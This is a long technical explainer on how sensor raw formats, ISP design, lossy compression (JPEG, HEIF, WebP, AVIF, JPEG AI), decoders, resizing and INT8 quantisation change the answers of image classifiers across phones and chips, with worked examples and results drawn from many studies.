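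The researchers used a collection of 5.2 million images from 424 examinations. MobileNetV3, with about a million weights, was right on 97.14% of ordinary colour images and 96.20% of images in the Bayer pattern. A network with 62,976 weights reached 90.61% on Bayer images. Adding Viterbi decoding, which finds the most likely sequence of organs from a series of predictions, raised this to 93.06%. The decoding corrects isolated mistakes, since a capsule that has reached the small intestine is unlikely to be back in the stomach one frame later.

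The researchers simulated raw images for these networks by deleting two of the three colour values at each pixel of finished colour images. The inputs therefore still had any white balance, tone mapping and noise reduction applied to the originals. The experiment shows that a small network can work without demosaicing, but it didn't test removing the other stages.

Consistent images are also unusually easy to get with the capsule, because it carries its own lights. Even so, bubbles and leftover food sometimes caused the model to make errors, and in one examination it detected the small intestine 4,680 frames too early.

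The researchers estimate that their system would use 89.9% less energy than a conventional capsule before reaching the small intestine. Most of this reduction probably comes from taking fewer pictures and not transmitting them, and a smaller part from skipping demosaicing.

Leaving out demosaicing can sharply reduce accuracy, though. Bause and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which SqueezeNet, another small network, recognised hand postures with 98.28% accuracy after a simple form of demosaicing, but with less than 25% accuracy on Bayer images.

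### A sensor the model has never seen

Most of these experiments used the same sensor for training and testing. That suits a capsule but not an app that has to run on many phones, because raw images keep differences between sensors in colour filters, black level and noise that an ISP partly removes.

The Arm team tested this by training a MobileNet on simulated images from one sensor and testing it on simulated images from another. Without an ISP, accuracy fell from 53.9% to 31.7%. With an ISP tuned for each sensor, it fell by 4.3 points. The paper reports a 21.8-point loss without an ISP, which makes the ISP's advantage 17.5 points, but the two accuracy figures differ by 22.2 points.

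*RAW-Adapter* reports a newer test, in which a network made raw images from one camera resemble those from another. A detector trained on images from a Nikon camera scored 87.7% on that camera's images, 87.2% on imitation iPhone X images and 87.5% on imitation Galaxy S9 images. Changing the sensor had a larger effect on a different model, which labeled every part of a scene. That model was trained on iPhone XS Max images, and its score fell from 57.55% to 54.21% for the iPhone X and 48.80% for the Galaxy S9.

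The detector only had to find three kinds of object, which it may have recognised mostly by shape, while labelling a whole scene could depend more on colour. When the researchers added a small trainable processing stage and passed some of its information to the scene-labelling model, the loss on the Galaxy S9 images fell from 8.75 to about 1.5 points. So processing still helped with a new sensor, even though it didn't have to produce an attractive photograph.

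*RAWild* also reports that accuracy drops sharply when the colour of the light, the exposure or the bit depth differs from the training conditions. Its processing network helped when a detector was trained on images from several cameras. On a mixture of the PASCALRAW and LOD photographs, the network raised average precision from 0.61 to 0.69. But the training images came from both cameras, so this result doesn't show how well the detector would work with a new camera.

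Real raw photographs of the same scenes from several cameras would make a better test, but they are scarce. *MERIT* includes 57 groups of matching raw images from different cameras, 285 images in all, collected to test conversion between cameras. That is too few for a precise estimate of instability. A larger set with object labels could show how often a model's answer changes on a phone not used in its training.

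### One converter for two phones

A simpler way to avoid differences between phones' ISPs is to convert every phone's raw files with the same software. Cidon and colleagues got the 11.5% reduction in instability between the Samsung phone and the iPhone this way. If that figure is relative, an instability of 8% would fall to about 7%. The improvement was small but appeared in all five object categories, and accuracy hardly changed.

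A common converter can't remove some differences, such as those between lenses and sensors. The model may also have limited the benefit, because the team didn't retrain MobileNetV2 on the converted images and its weights still came from ordinary photographs.

Another problem is that only two of their five phones could save raw files. Newer phones offer more choice but no common format. *MERIT* lists Apple ProRAW, Samsung Expert RAW and the standard DNG files on Android devices as examples of how varied phone raw images have become.

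### Processing designed for a model

Engineers can redesign the ISP for a model instead of removing it. Buckler and colleagues proposed a camera with a separate low-power mode for computer vision. In this mode, the sensor would combine each 2 × 2 block of pixels into one colour pixel instead of demosaicing, discarding one of the block's two green readings. It would also measure brightness in logarithmic steps, which are finer in dark areas, instead of using gamma encoding. Five bits per value were enough for most of the tasks they tested. They estimate that the mode would save about 75% of the energy used by the sensor and ISP, but they based this figure on a simplified energy model and did not build the camera.

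*VisionISP* (Wu, Isikdogan and colleagues, 2019) keeps the ordinary ISP and adds trainable stages after it. One adjusts brightness and boosts local detail, and another shrinks the image in a way meant to preserve features that help a detector. On a driving dataset, average precision was 0.735 with ordinary shrinking and 0.782 with both new stages. When the researchers reduced the output of the new stages from 8 bits to 4, average precision was 0.762, still higher than with ordinary shrinking, using half as much data.

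Unlike the Arm team, Wu and colleagues found a large benefit from noise reduction. They tuned it to preserve the features that a neural network uses, and it raised average precision from 0.349 to 0.421 even at the lowest noise level they tested. The two teams' results may differ because Wu and colleagues added strong artificial noise. The difference could also depend on whether their detector had trained on noisy images, which they don't report.

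A trainable ISP can also help a model whose weights stay fixed. In *RawVLA*, Liu and colleagues trained a small network to set the exposure, white balance, colour matrix and tone curve for each image. They adjusted this network according to how well the robot-control model chose the robot's movements, without changing that model's weights. Across three models and five lighting levels in simulation, the average success rate rose from 43.01% with the default ISP to 68.82% with the trained one.

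Nearly all the benefit came in poor lighting. In normal light, one model, PI0.5, succeeded in 96.75% of runs with the default ISP and 96.10% with the new one. In extremely low light, its success rate rose from 3.60% with the default ISP to 38.72% with the new one. The new ISP was trained on examples from the difficult lighting conditions, while the default ISP used fixed settings.

Training the ISP did not always help. Liu and colleagues trained four other learned ISPs for the same robot models. The models' average success rates with these ISPs ranged from 9.50% to 42.26%, all lower than with the default ISP. Most of the four were originally designed to detect objects in still photographs, and the robot models may have needed steadier brightness and colour from one frame to the next.

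An ISP trained only for a model can also produce pictures that look wrong to people. This is a problem in a car if the driver and the driving software use the same camera. *UniISP* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to serve both people and models. The network learns to produce natural-looking pictures, while a separate connection passes information from the raw image directly to the recognition model.

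## How much does lossy compression change the answer?

Lossy compression can change many of a model's answers without lowering its accuracy. When Cidon and colleagues saved the same photographs at three JPEG quality settings, MobileNetV2's accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.5%. But for 7.6% of the photographs, the model was right at one setting and wrong at another. Accuracy does fall when compression leaves little data for each pixel the model receives. Bird species classifiers have lost more than 20 percentage points this way.

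### How JPEG encoding works

Most compressed images still use the classic JPEG standard of 1992, according to *Artifact Filtering versus Artifact-Compensated Training in JPEG to JPEG AI Recompression* (2026). A JPEG encoder works in six steps:

1. It converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Brightness is Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and the colour channels record how far blue and red differ from it.
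2. It usually averages each colour channel over squares of 2 × 2 pixels, which is called colour subsampling. This halves the amount of data, because four pixels now need four brightness values and two colour values instead of twelve values.
3. It divides each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values.
4. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns.
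5. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. This is called quantisation.
6. It stores the whole numbers compactly, with short codes for common values and for long runs of zeros. This step, called entropy coding, loses nothing.

The transform calculates the strength of each pattern, called a coefficient, as follows:

F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x,y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

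The sum runs over the 64 positions in the block, and f(x,y) is the value at position (x,y) minus 128. The indices u and v run from 0 to 7 and set how finely the pattern alternates across and down the block. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 otherwise. The coefficient for u = v = 0 is eight times the average of f over the block.

Nearly all the loss comes from steps 2 and 5. Step 5 takes its step sizes from a base table, which the encoder scales according to the quality setting. The usual formula is in Debian's *jcparam.c*, a source file from the widely used libjpeg library. The scale is 200 − 2Q per cent for a quality Q of 50 or more, and 5,000/Q per cent below 50. The encoder rounds each scaled step size to a whole number, with a minimum of 1.

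The table follows one coefficient of 37 whose entry in the base table is 16.

| Quality | Scale | Step | 37 ÷ step | Stored number | Value after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 1 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 85 | 30% | 5 | 7.4 | 7 | 35 |
| 50 | 100% | 16 | 2.3 | 2 | 32 |

A lower quality setting makes coefficients less accurate on average, but some become more accurate. For example, a coefficient of 48 with the same table entry decodes to 50 at quality 85 but to exactly 48 at quality 50. Because changing the quality also changes which coefficients have errors, a model can lose some correct answers and gain others.

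### What disappears first

Compression removes faint, fine texture first, so the weave of a cloth disappears well before the outline of a bottle in front of it. The standard base table has entries of about 10 to 16 for the coarsest brightness patterns and about 100 for the finest. At quality 85, a fine pattern with an entry of 99 gets a rounding step of 30, so a coefficient of 12 rounds to zero and the pattern is lost. Fine colour detail also disappears early, because of the subsampling and the larger entries in the colour table.

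Block edges appear because the encoder rounds each block separately. At quality 10, the rounding step for a block's average is 80, so the possible decoded averages are 10 brightness levels apart. Suppose two neighbouring blocks of a smooth wall have averages of 112 and 114. They decode to 108 and 118, so an invisible difference of 2 levels becomes a visible edge of 10. At quality 50, rounding changes a block's average by at most one level.

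Compression also leaves ripples, called ringing, around sharp edges. The encoder represents an edge as a sum of many fine patterns that cancel each other on either side of it. When the encoder removes some of these patterns, the rest no longer cancel.

### HEIF, WebP and AVIF

HEIF with HEVC coding, WebP and AVIF introduce different errors from JPEG because their encoders first predict each block from neighbouring pixels that they have already encoded, then transform and round only the difference between the prediction and the real block. If the prediction is 120 everywhere and the real values are all 123, the encoder may round the difference of 3 to zero. The decoder then returns 120, which matches the neighbours' brightness. JPEG could round the same block's average up or down, regardless of its neighbours.

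HEVC and AV1, the video format behind AVIF, can also use large blocks for a plain wall and small ones around a bottle's outline. WebP is based on the older VP8 video format, which offers fewer block sizes. All three formats apply filters that smooth the joins between blocks, so strong compression tends to make a picture soft instead of blocky. These filters can also remove real texture.

Two files can therefore look the same to a person and still give a model different pixel values. PNG is a useful control because it is lossless. It also predicts pixels from their neighbours, but stores every difference exactly, so the decoded image matches the input.

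Newer formats need less data for the same visual quality. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) reports that AVIF files are about half the size of comparable JPEGs, and WebP files about 30% smaller. But the advantage depends on the subject. *The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (2025) reports that WebP and AVIF sometimes do worse than JPEG on landscapes and natural textures, while AVIF does best on diagrams, logos and text. These comparisons are based on how images look to people, so they don't show which format best preserves a model's answers.

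### The same photographs in seven versions

Cidon and colleagues ran two compression experiments on raw photographs from the Samsung Galaxy S10 and the iPhone XR. They converted every photograph with ImageMagick and varied only how they saved the result. The first experiment compared JPEG files at three quality settings, and the second compared four formats, each with its default settings.

| Version | Average file size | Accuracy | Instability within the experiment |
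|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 100 | 3.05 MB | 54.0% | 7.6% across three qualities |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 0.65 MB | 54.3% | |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.25 MB | 54.5% | |
| JPEG, default | 1.54 MB | 53.9% | 9.66% across four formats |
| PNG | 6.49 MB | 53.9% | |
| WebP, default | 0.29 MB | 55.2% | |
| HEIF, default | 0.57 MB | 54.4% | |

Each set of versions came from the same raw files, so camera noise, focus and exposure can't explain the changed answers. This makes the cause easier to isolate than in the comparisons between phones.

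Changing the format may have had no more effect than changing the quality. The two instability figures suggest a larger effect for format, but they pool different numbers of versions. Converting them to pairs, as for the five phones, gives an average instability of 5.1% for two qualities and between 4.8% and 6.4% for two formats.

The default settings also mix the effect of the format with the effect of compression strength, because the average JPEG was more than five times as large as the average WebP file. A fairer test would match the file sizes or the visual quality. It would also report each lossy format's instability against PNG alone, to show how many answers each kind of compression changes. The single figure of 9.66% also counts disagreements between the lossy formats.

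If the instability between quality 100 and quality 50 was the average 5.1%, going from quality 100 to quality 50 gained the model correct answers on about 2.8% of the photographs and lost them on about 2.3%, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled. The slightly higher accuracy on the smaller files isn't good evidence that compression helps, because chance could produce a difference this small.

Instability is about 5% for a pair of file versions, not far below the 6% to 10% for an average pair of phones. The same photograph can be unstable for several reasons, so we can't conclude from these figures that compression causes most of the difference between phones.

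### Why accuracy held up

Photographs saved at quality 50 were a twelfth the size of those saved at quality 100, yet accuracy didn't fall. The main reason is probably that the model's software shrinks each photograph after decoding it. The usual preprocessing reduces a phone photograph to about 341 by 256 pixels before cropping. At 0.25 MB, the quality 50 file holds about 2 million bits, or 23 for each pixel of the shrunken picture, which is close to the 24 bits per pixel of an uncompressed colour picture.

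Shrinking the image also hides the compression errors inside each block. An 8 × 8 block in a 12-megapixel photograph ends up smaller than a single pixel of the shrunken image. If the software averages the pixels properly, shrinking would have removed most of the texture lost to compression anyway, and the remaining error is mainly in each block's average.

These remaining errors can still add up, because compression can shift a whole area in the same direction instead of producing random errors that cancel. At quality 50, a block's decoded average can only take values two brightness levels apart, so a plain wall with an average of 112.8 comes back as 112. Nearly every block of the wall rounds the same way, which darkens the whole wall by 0.8 of a level. In the linear example with the water bottle, darkening the whole image by one level was enough to change the label, though the wall is only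 part of the picture.

### When the compressed picture is already small

Compression reduces accuracy much more when the picture is already small. Zheng, Salamah and colleagues (2026), in *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision*, shrank and cropped pictures to 224 × 224 pixels before compressing them, then tested five fixed classifiers. They measured compression in bits per pixel (the file size in bits divided by the number of pixels). The table shows their results for standard JPEG without colour subsampling.

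| Classifier and pictures | Light compression | Stronger compression | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 71.86% at 10.10 bits | 69.54% at 2.02 bits | 2.3 points |
| MnasNet, ImageNet | 73.41% at 10.10 bits | 71.20% at 1.93 bits | 2.2 points |
| ConvNeXt-tiny, ImageNet | 82.14% at 10.10 bits | 78.16% at 1.86 bits | 4.0 points |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | 81.13% at 10.10 bits | 75.61% at 1.99 bits | 5.5 points |
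| ResNet-18, birds | 55.23% at 8.74 bits | 34.92% at 0.22 bits | 20.3 points |
| MobileNetV2, birds | 63.40% at 8.74 bits | 40.85% at 0.25 bits | 22.6 points |
| MnasNet, birds | 65.83% at 8.74 bits | 40.97% at 0.25 bits | 24.9 points |

The birds belong to 200 species, some of which differ only in small markings. Their files were also much smaller, so the two parts of the table don't show how much of the larger fall comes from the harder task.

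On ImageNet, the more accurate networks lost more accuracy under compression. They are also larger. ConvNeXt-tiny and Swin-T have about 28 million weights each, while MobileNetV2 has about 3.5 million. By contrast, when researchers trained networks on raw images, the small networks lost the most. Perhaps the larger networks get some of their extra accuracy from fine detail, which JPEG removes first. The results are recent, but the newest of these classifiers dates from 2022.

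The results are relevant to an app that sends a small picture to a server, or a security camera that stores low-resolution images. They are less relevant to a phone that saves a full-size photograph and shrinks it later. If the 0.25 MB files in the earlier experiment kept all 12 megapixels, they had only about 0.17 bits per pixel, fewer than the bird pictures. But each pixel of the shrunken picture was computed from many original pixels, so it drew on far more data.

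### Missing detail or unfamiliar errors?

A model can fail on a compressed picture because compression has removed useful detail or because the model wasn't trained on the errors compression introduces. Retraining helps to separate these causes, since it can teach a model to handle unfamiliar errors but can't restore lost detail.

*Are Visual Recognition Models Robust to Image Compression?* (Janeiro, Frolov and colleagues, 2023) tested Swin-T on ImageNet pictures compressed with BPG, a format based on HEVC. Accuracy was 81% on the original pictures and 59.5% at 0.1 bits per pixel. After 30 more rounds of training on pictures with the same compression, it rose to 73%. The training recovered 13.5 of the 21.5 lost points, so at least 63% of the loss came from compression errors the model hadn't been trained on. The rest may have come from missing detail, or more training might have recovered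 some of it.

The best format depended on the task. BPG hurt classification least, ahead of WebP and a codec based on neural networks. But in object detection, BPG and WebP caused larger losses than the neural codecs did.

Which codec gives higher accuracy can also depend on file size. In *Quantization-aware Matrix Factorization for Low Bit Rate Image Compression* (2024), ResNet-50 was more accurate with a codec called QMF than with JPEG, but only up to about 0.30 bits per pixel. Comparing codecs only at their default settings can't show this kind of crossover.

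In the undated paper *Deep Layers Beware*, Nayak and Friedland trained classifiers on JPEG pictures from the start. On four collections of ordinary photographs and textures, cutting the files to 14–33% of their original size changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. On two collections of 32 × 32 pixel pictures, accuracy fell from 96% to 85% and from 83% to 64%. A picture that small has only 16 JPEG blocks, so each block holds a large part of the object. So developers who control both the training pictures and the camera can compress quite strongly if the pictures aren't tiny.

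### JPEG settings made for models

JPEG's standard step sizes suit human eyes, which notice errors in broad areas more easily than errors in fine texture. Zheng and colleagues looked for step sizes that suit classifiers instead. Their method, J4D, keeps the classifier's weights fixed and adjusts the 128 entries in the two JPEG tables to minimise:

classification error + λ × bits per pixel

A larger λ gives smaller files, and a smaller λ gives more accurate answers. The difficulty is that ordinary rounding jumps from one whole number to the next, so the training method can't calculate how a small change in a step would affect the result. During training, J4D therefore replaces each rounded coefficient with a weighted average of nearby allowed values:

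Q(C) = Σ Ĉ e^(−α(C − Ĉ)²) / Σ e^(−α(C − Ĉ)²)

C is the original coefficient, and Ĉ runs through the allowed values, which are multiples of the step. The researchers set α to 100, so the nearest value gets almost all the weight and the result is nearly the same as ordinary rounding. But the formula is smooth, so training can improve the steps gradually.

On the bird pictures, MobileNetV2's accuracy rose from 40.85% with standard JPEG to 52.45% with J4D at almost the same file size. On ImageNet, at about 2 bits per pixel, J4D raised accuracy by only 0.9 points for MobileNetV2 and 2.2 points for Swin-T. With J4D, MobileNetV2 could also match its accuracy on lightly compressed standard JPEGs while using 49% less data. J4D files are still ordinary JPEGs, so existing decoders can open them.

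For the bird pictures, J4D's learned tables generally used smaller steps than standard JPEG for fine patterns and larger steps for coarse ones. Classifiers apparently need the fine edges that JPEG normally throws away and can tolerate more error in the smooth parts. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-tiny gained the most on ImageNet and had also lost the most under standard JPEG, which fits the idea that they depend more on fine detail.

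Each classifier did best with the table made for it, but a table made for one classifier usually beat standard JPEG on another. A shared table trained for three classifiers at once did about as well as the individual tables. This is useful for edge devices because a camera maker can't know which model every app will use.

The learned tables might not suit full-size phone photographs, though. A detail two pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture is about 23 pixels wide in a 12-megapixel photograph, or nearly three JPEG blocks. The coarsest coefficients in the full-size file therefore hold most of what the model will see once the photograph is shrunk, and a table that rounds them more roughly to protect finer patterns could hurt accuracy. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure instability either, so it is unclear whether their tables make answers more consistent between devices.

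### Colour subsampling

Zheng and colleagues left out colour subsampling because earlier work had found that it usually worsens the trade-off between file size and accuracy. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) gives a stronger warning, based on tests of pictures that the researchers had optimised as inputs for models that take both images and text.

For three such models, saving the pictures as JPEGs at quality 95 lowered average accuracy by 5.2, 4.2 and 34.0 percentage points. Colour subsampling alone lowered it by 4.3, 4.5 and 33.9 points, while JPEG compression without subsampling did not lower accuracy. Ordinary photographs should be much less sensitive, because their useful information doesn't depend on carefully chosen colours in individual pixels. But a quality setting of 95, or even 100, doesn't guarantee that a JPEG preserves the colours.

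Shrinking a large photograph also hides most of this loss, because each pixel of the model's input then covers many of the 2 × 2 squares. The loss can still affect an app that reads thin coloured lines on a test strip in a full-size crop, because the crop isn't shrunk.

### AVIF, JPEG XL and JPEG AI

Recent comparisons of newer image formats for recognition often test faces compressed into very small files, such as those that fit in a printed barcode. *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (2026) recommends JPEG AI and finds AVIF and WebP competitive, but advises against HEIF and JPEG 2000 for strong compression. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* cites a ranking by NIST, the US standards agency, that puts WebP first, followed by AVIF, HEIF and JPEG 2000. In that work, reducing the resolution did less damage than compressing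 more strongly. A phone photograph can be a thousand times larger than these files, so the ranking may not apply to it.

*Scaling Training Data with Lossy Image Compression* (2024) studied JPEG XL on tasks including the classification of food photographs. It trained a new model for each combination of file size and number of pictures to find the best use of limited storage. Its results therefore don't show whether a fixed model would change its answers when a phone switches to JPEG XL.

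JPEG AI replaces the fixed wave patterns with neural networks. One network turns the picture into a grid of learned features at a sixteenth of its width and height. The encoder rounds and stores these features, and another network rebuilds the picture from them. The first part of the standard appeared in 2025, and the file format followed in April 2026 (ISO, 2026).

*An Overview of the JPEG AI Learning-Based Image Coding Standard* (Esenlik, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that JPEG AI needed 14% to 27% less data than VVC, the successor to HEVC, for the same average score on seven measures of visual quality. However, it did worse than VVC on letters in screenshots. If an app reads bottle labels, that task should therefore be tested separately, even if JPEG AI works well for recognising the bottle.

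The standard permits three decoders of different complexity, which can produce different pictures from the same file. The simplest needs about 13,000 multiplications per pixel, or about 156 billion for a 12-megapixel photograph. That is about 500 times as many as MobileNetV2 needs to classify the result. Phones can handle this, and the JPEG committee has demonstrated real-time decoding of 4K images on a Huawei Mate50 Pro. But classifying the stored features directly, without rebuilding the picture, would be more efficient.

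The committee designed JPEG AI with this use in mind, although the first version focuses on images for people to view. The review *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) lists classification among the tasks the standard considers for compressed data. A classifier that works on compressed data would need training on JPEG AI's features, so a developer couldn't reuse MobileNetV2 with its existing weights.

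*On the impact of learning-based image compression on computer vision tasks* (Akamatsu, Testolina and Upenik, 2024) reports that, for ordinary decoded pictures, JPEG AI did better than conventional codecs and other learned ones. The study mainly tested classification, and it used a version of JPEG AI from before the standard was complete. A test of consistency would save the same phone photographs as JPEG, HEIF, AVIF, JPEG XL and JPEG AI at matched file sizes, then count how many answers changed. No such experiment seems to have been published.

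*Artifact Filtering versus Artifact-Compensated Training in JPEG to JPEG AI Recompression* points out that a JPEG AI encoder trained on uncompressed pictures treats JPEG's block edges and ripples as part of the scene. The encoder uses data to preserve them, then adds errors of its own. If a cloud service converts a phone's JPEG photographs to JPEG AI, a vision model may therefore receive both kinds of error in the same picture.

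## Can the same image file give different answers on different devices?

The same image file can give different answers on different devices, because the devices may decode it into different pixels or resize it differently. But when Cidon and colleagues ran one model on identical JPEG files on five phones, the answer differed between phones for only 0.64% of the images. Different answers are more common when an app resizes images differently from the software used in training, or when the model uses 8-bit arithmetic that two chips round differently.

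### How one JPEG becomes different pixels

A JPEG decoder multiplies each stored number by its step size and adds up the wave patterns in each block. It then enlarges the colour channels to full size and converts the result to red, green and blue. Decoders can differ in how they do each step after the multiplication.

Adding up the patterns, called the inverse transform, takes many multiplications by cosines. *SysNoise* (2023), a study of mismatches between training and deployment software, explains that some decoders use a faster version that can reduce image quality. The error is usually tiny, but rounding can enlarge it. If one decoder computes a brightness of 112.49 and another 112.51, they store 112 and 113.

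Restoring subsampled colour can cause larger differences. Suppose two neighbouring values in the red-difference channel are 100 and 140, and each covers two adjacent pixels. A simple decoder copies them, giving 100, 100, 140, 140. A decoder that smooths the values mixes three quarters of the nearer one with a quarter of the farther one, so the middle two pixels become 110 and 130. In the usual JPEG conversion, a difference of 10 in this channel changes red by about 14 levels and green by about 7 in the opposite direction. These differences appear along coloured edges, such as the border of a bottle's label.

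Many hardware decoders output a YUV format, which stores brightness (Y) separately from colour (U and V), instead of red, green and blue. One such format, NV12, stores one U and one V value for each 2 × 2 square of pixels, as most JPEGs do, so it needs 12 bits per pixel instead of 24. A common version also scales brightness from the range 0 to 255 down to 16 to 235, so the greys 102 and 103 both become 104, and both convert back to 102.

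The conversion back can also vary. *SysNoise* gives an exact formula for red and a faster integer version:

- Exact: R = 1.164383(Y − 16) + 1.596027(V − 128), rounded to the nearest whole number
- Integer: R = (298(Y − 16) + 409(V − 128) + 128) ÷ 256, rounded down

For a grey pixel with Y = 159 and V = 128, the exact formula gives 167 and the integer version gives 166.

Some decoders can't open a file that others can. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026) compared 12 decoders on 276 WhatsApp pictures whose files contained an empty table marker. One decoder opened none of them, and the other 11 opened them all. Nine of the 12 failed to return an ordinary three-channel picture from a valid four-channel JPEG.

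### Identical files on five phones

Cidon and colleagues also tested phones' software and processors without using the cameras. They wrote an app that used MobileNetV2 to classify photographs from Caltech101, a collection of object pictures. They used Firebase Test Lab, a service for testing apps on remote phones, to run the app on a Samsung Galaxy Note8, a Huawei Mate RS, a Google Pixel 2, a Sony XZ3 and a Xiaomi Mi 8 Pro. None of these phones had been in the camera experiment.

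The Huawei and the Xiaomi produced identical labels and confidence scores. The other three phones also agreed with one another, but their results differed slightly from the first two. The researchers then computed an MD5 hash of each decoded picture, a short code that almost certainly changes if any pixel changes. The Huawei and Xiaomi hashes differed from the others, so the pixels were already different before the model ran. There was no instability with PNG files.

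Phones in the same group always agreed, so any two phones from different groups would show the full 0.64% instability. Six of the ten pairs combine phones from different groups, so the average across all pairs was about 0.38%. When phones took their own photographs, the average was 6% to 10%. Decoding therefore probably accounts for a small part of the difference between phones, although the two experiments used different pictures and different phones.

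The test shows that several different processors can give the same answers when they receive the same pixels. The operating system seems to have mattered only through its JPEG decoder. But the phones date from 2017 and 2018, and the paper doesn't report how many photographs the team tested or which number format the model used. So the result can't rule out rare processor effects, or differences in 8-bit models or on newer AI chips.

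### Eight-bit models and newer chips

Quantisation stores a model's weights and intermediate values with less precision, often as 8-bit integers (INT8) instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. This makes the model smaller and often faster. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same ResNet-50 file on several processors and counted, for each pair of processors, how many of 1,000 ImageNet pictures got the same label on both.

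| Processors compared | Same label, 32-bit model | Same label, INT8 model |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson CPU and Raspberry Pi 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| i.MX8M-Nano and Raspberry Pi 5 | 1,000 | 965 |
| i.MX8M-Nano and Intel Core i9 | 1,000 | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 and Intel Core i9 | 1,000 | 958 |
| Jetson GPU and Jetson CPU | 1,000 | 961 |

Only the first pair used the same integer kernel. In an INT8 layer, this low-level routine multiplies, adds up the products, scales the total and rounds it back to 8 bits. If one kernel gets 41.499 before rounding and another gets 41.501, they pass 41 and 42 to the next layer. Shin counted every changed label, including changes from one wrong label to another, so instability may be lower than the 3.5% to 4.2% of labels that changed.

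INT8 models can also give identical outputs on different devices. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) tested two models on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Raspberry Pi 5. On 500 ImageNet pictures per model, the INT8 outputs matched byte for byte, even though the two processors appear to have used different instructions. The findings probably differ because of the software used to run the models, which was ONNX Runtime in Shin's test and TensorFlow Lite in this one.

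Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also explain how some Intel-type processors can produce different INT8 results. One instruction adds two products and stores the sum as a signed 16-bit number, which can't exceed 32,767. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 is 36,900, which the processor reduces to 32,767. Different versions of the code pair the products differently, so they reduce different sums. The ARM processors in the test add the products without this limit.

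Changing the precision had a larger effect than changing the processor. On the Raspberry Pis, the INT8 and 32-bit versions of MobileNetV2 gave different labels to 40 of the 500 pictures, or 8%. An app that uses the INT8 version on one phone and the 32-bit version on another could therefore label the same image differently, even if the pixels are identical.

Newer accelerators can also fail without an error message. Shin sent an already quantised ResNet-50 to Qualcomm's Hexagon, an AI processor used in phones and cars. Hexagon's software ignored the scales that relate the model's integers to real values, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. With Qualcomm's quantisation tool, accuracy was 73.5%. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a comparison of larger AI accelerators, found an operation that produced three different outputs on AMD hardware in 10,000 runs with the same input.

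### One name for different resizing methods

Resizing software computes each new pixel from original pixels near the matching position. The common methods use different pixels and weights:

- Nearest neighbour copies the closest pixel.
- Basic bilinear resizing blends the closest 2 × 2 pixels, with more weight on the closer ones.
- Basic bicubic resizing uses 4 × 4 pixels and some negative weights, which keeps edges sharper.
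- Area resizing averages all the pixels that the new pixel covers.

The software must also choose the matching position. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, gives the usual formula when the centres of the two pictures line up:

position = n/s + ½(1/s − 1)

Here n is the new pixel's number, counting from zero, and s is the scale. At a quarter of the original size, the first new pixel falls at position 1.5, halfway between the second and third original pixels. Suppose the first four pixels in a row are white, black, black and white. Basic bilinear resizing blends the middle two and returns black, while area resizing returns mid-grey. A method that lines up the corners could start at position 0 and return white.

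Two libraries can use the name "bilinear" for different resizing calculations. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found that Pillow, a Python image library, widened its filter when shrinking a picture so that all the original pixels could contribute, while OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow kept the filter at a fixed width by default. Shrinking a circle to an eighth of its size with these fixed-width methods gave results much like copying every eighth pixel.

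The difference is greatest for large photographs. Each pixel of the model's input covers about 137 pixels of a 12-megapixel photograph, but fixed-width bilinear resizing uses only four of them, so more camera noise and compression errors reach the model.

Libraries also differ in smaller ways. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) reports that Pillow and OpenCV round differently, and *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026) notes that rounding can also differ when software calculates where to crop.

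Shrinking an image in stages can also change the result. Shocher reduced 50 image crops from 2,047 to 255 pixels in one to five steps. With the resizing methods in common libraries, some of a classifier's labels changed with the number of steps. This could happen on a phone if the camera hardware delivers a reduced frame and the app shrinks it again.

### What the mismatches cost

*SysNoise* trained 26 classifiers on ImageNet pictures prepared with DALI, Nvidia's image-loading library, then changed one part of the preparation at a time. It compared four decoders (DALI, Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg) and 11 resizing methods from Pillow and OpenCV. The table gives the accuracy losses, in percentage points, for some of the classifiers.

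| Classifier | Original accuracy | Average decoding loss | Average resizing loss | Worst resizing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet, for microcontrollers | 63.40% | 0.41 | 4.02 | 9.31 |
| MobileNetV2, half width | 64.94% | 1.98 | 2.04 | 3.14 |
| MobileNetV2, standard width | 73.12% | 1.39 | 1.48 | 2.43 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.96% | 1.02 | 1.01 | 2.05 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.69 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.10% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.47 |
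| Swin-Base | 83.54% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.27 |

Larger models in a family usually lost less, perhaps because they had fewer pictures with small margins. However, the widest MobileNetV2 lost 1.65 points from resizing, more than the standard version. MCUNet, the smallest model in the study, was the most sensitive to resizing but lost little from a change of decoder.

Converting pictures to YUV and back lowered ResNet-50's score by only 0.09 points. Vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches, were more sensitive. Swin-Tiny lost 1.21 points, and ViT-Base lost 0.93. In the ViT family, larger models lost more.

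For object detection, changing the decoder had almost no effect. Changing the resizing method lowered average precision by 0.4 to 1.1 points on average and by 3.15 points in the worst case.

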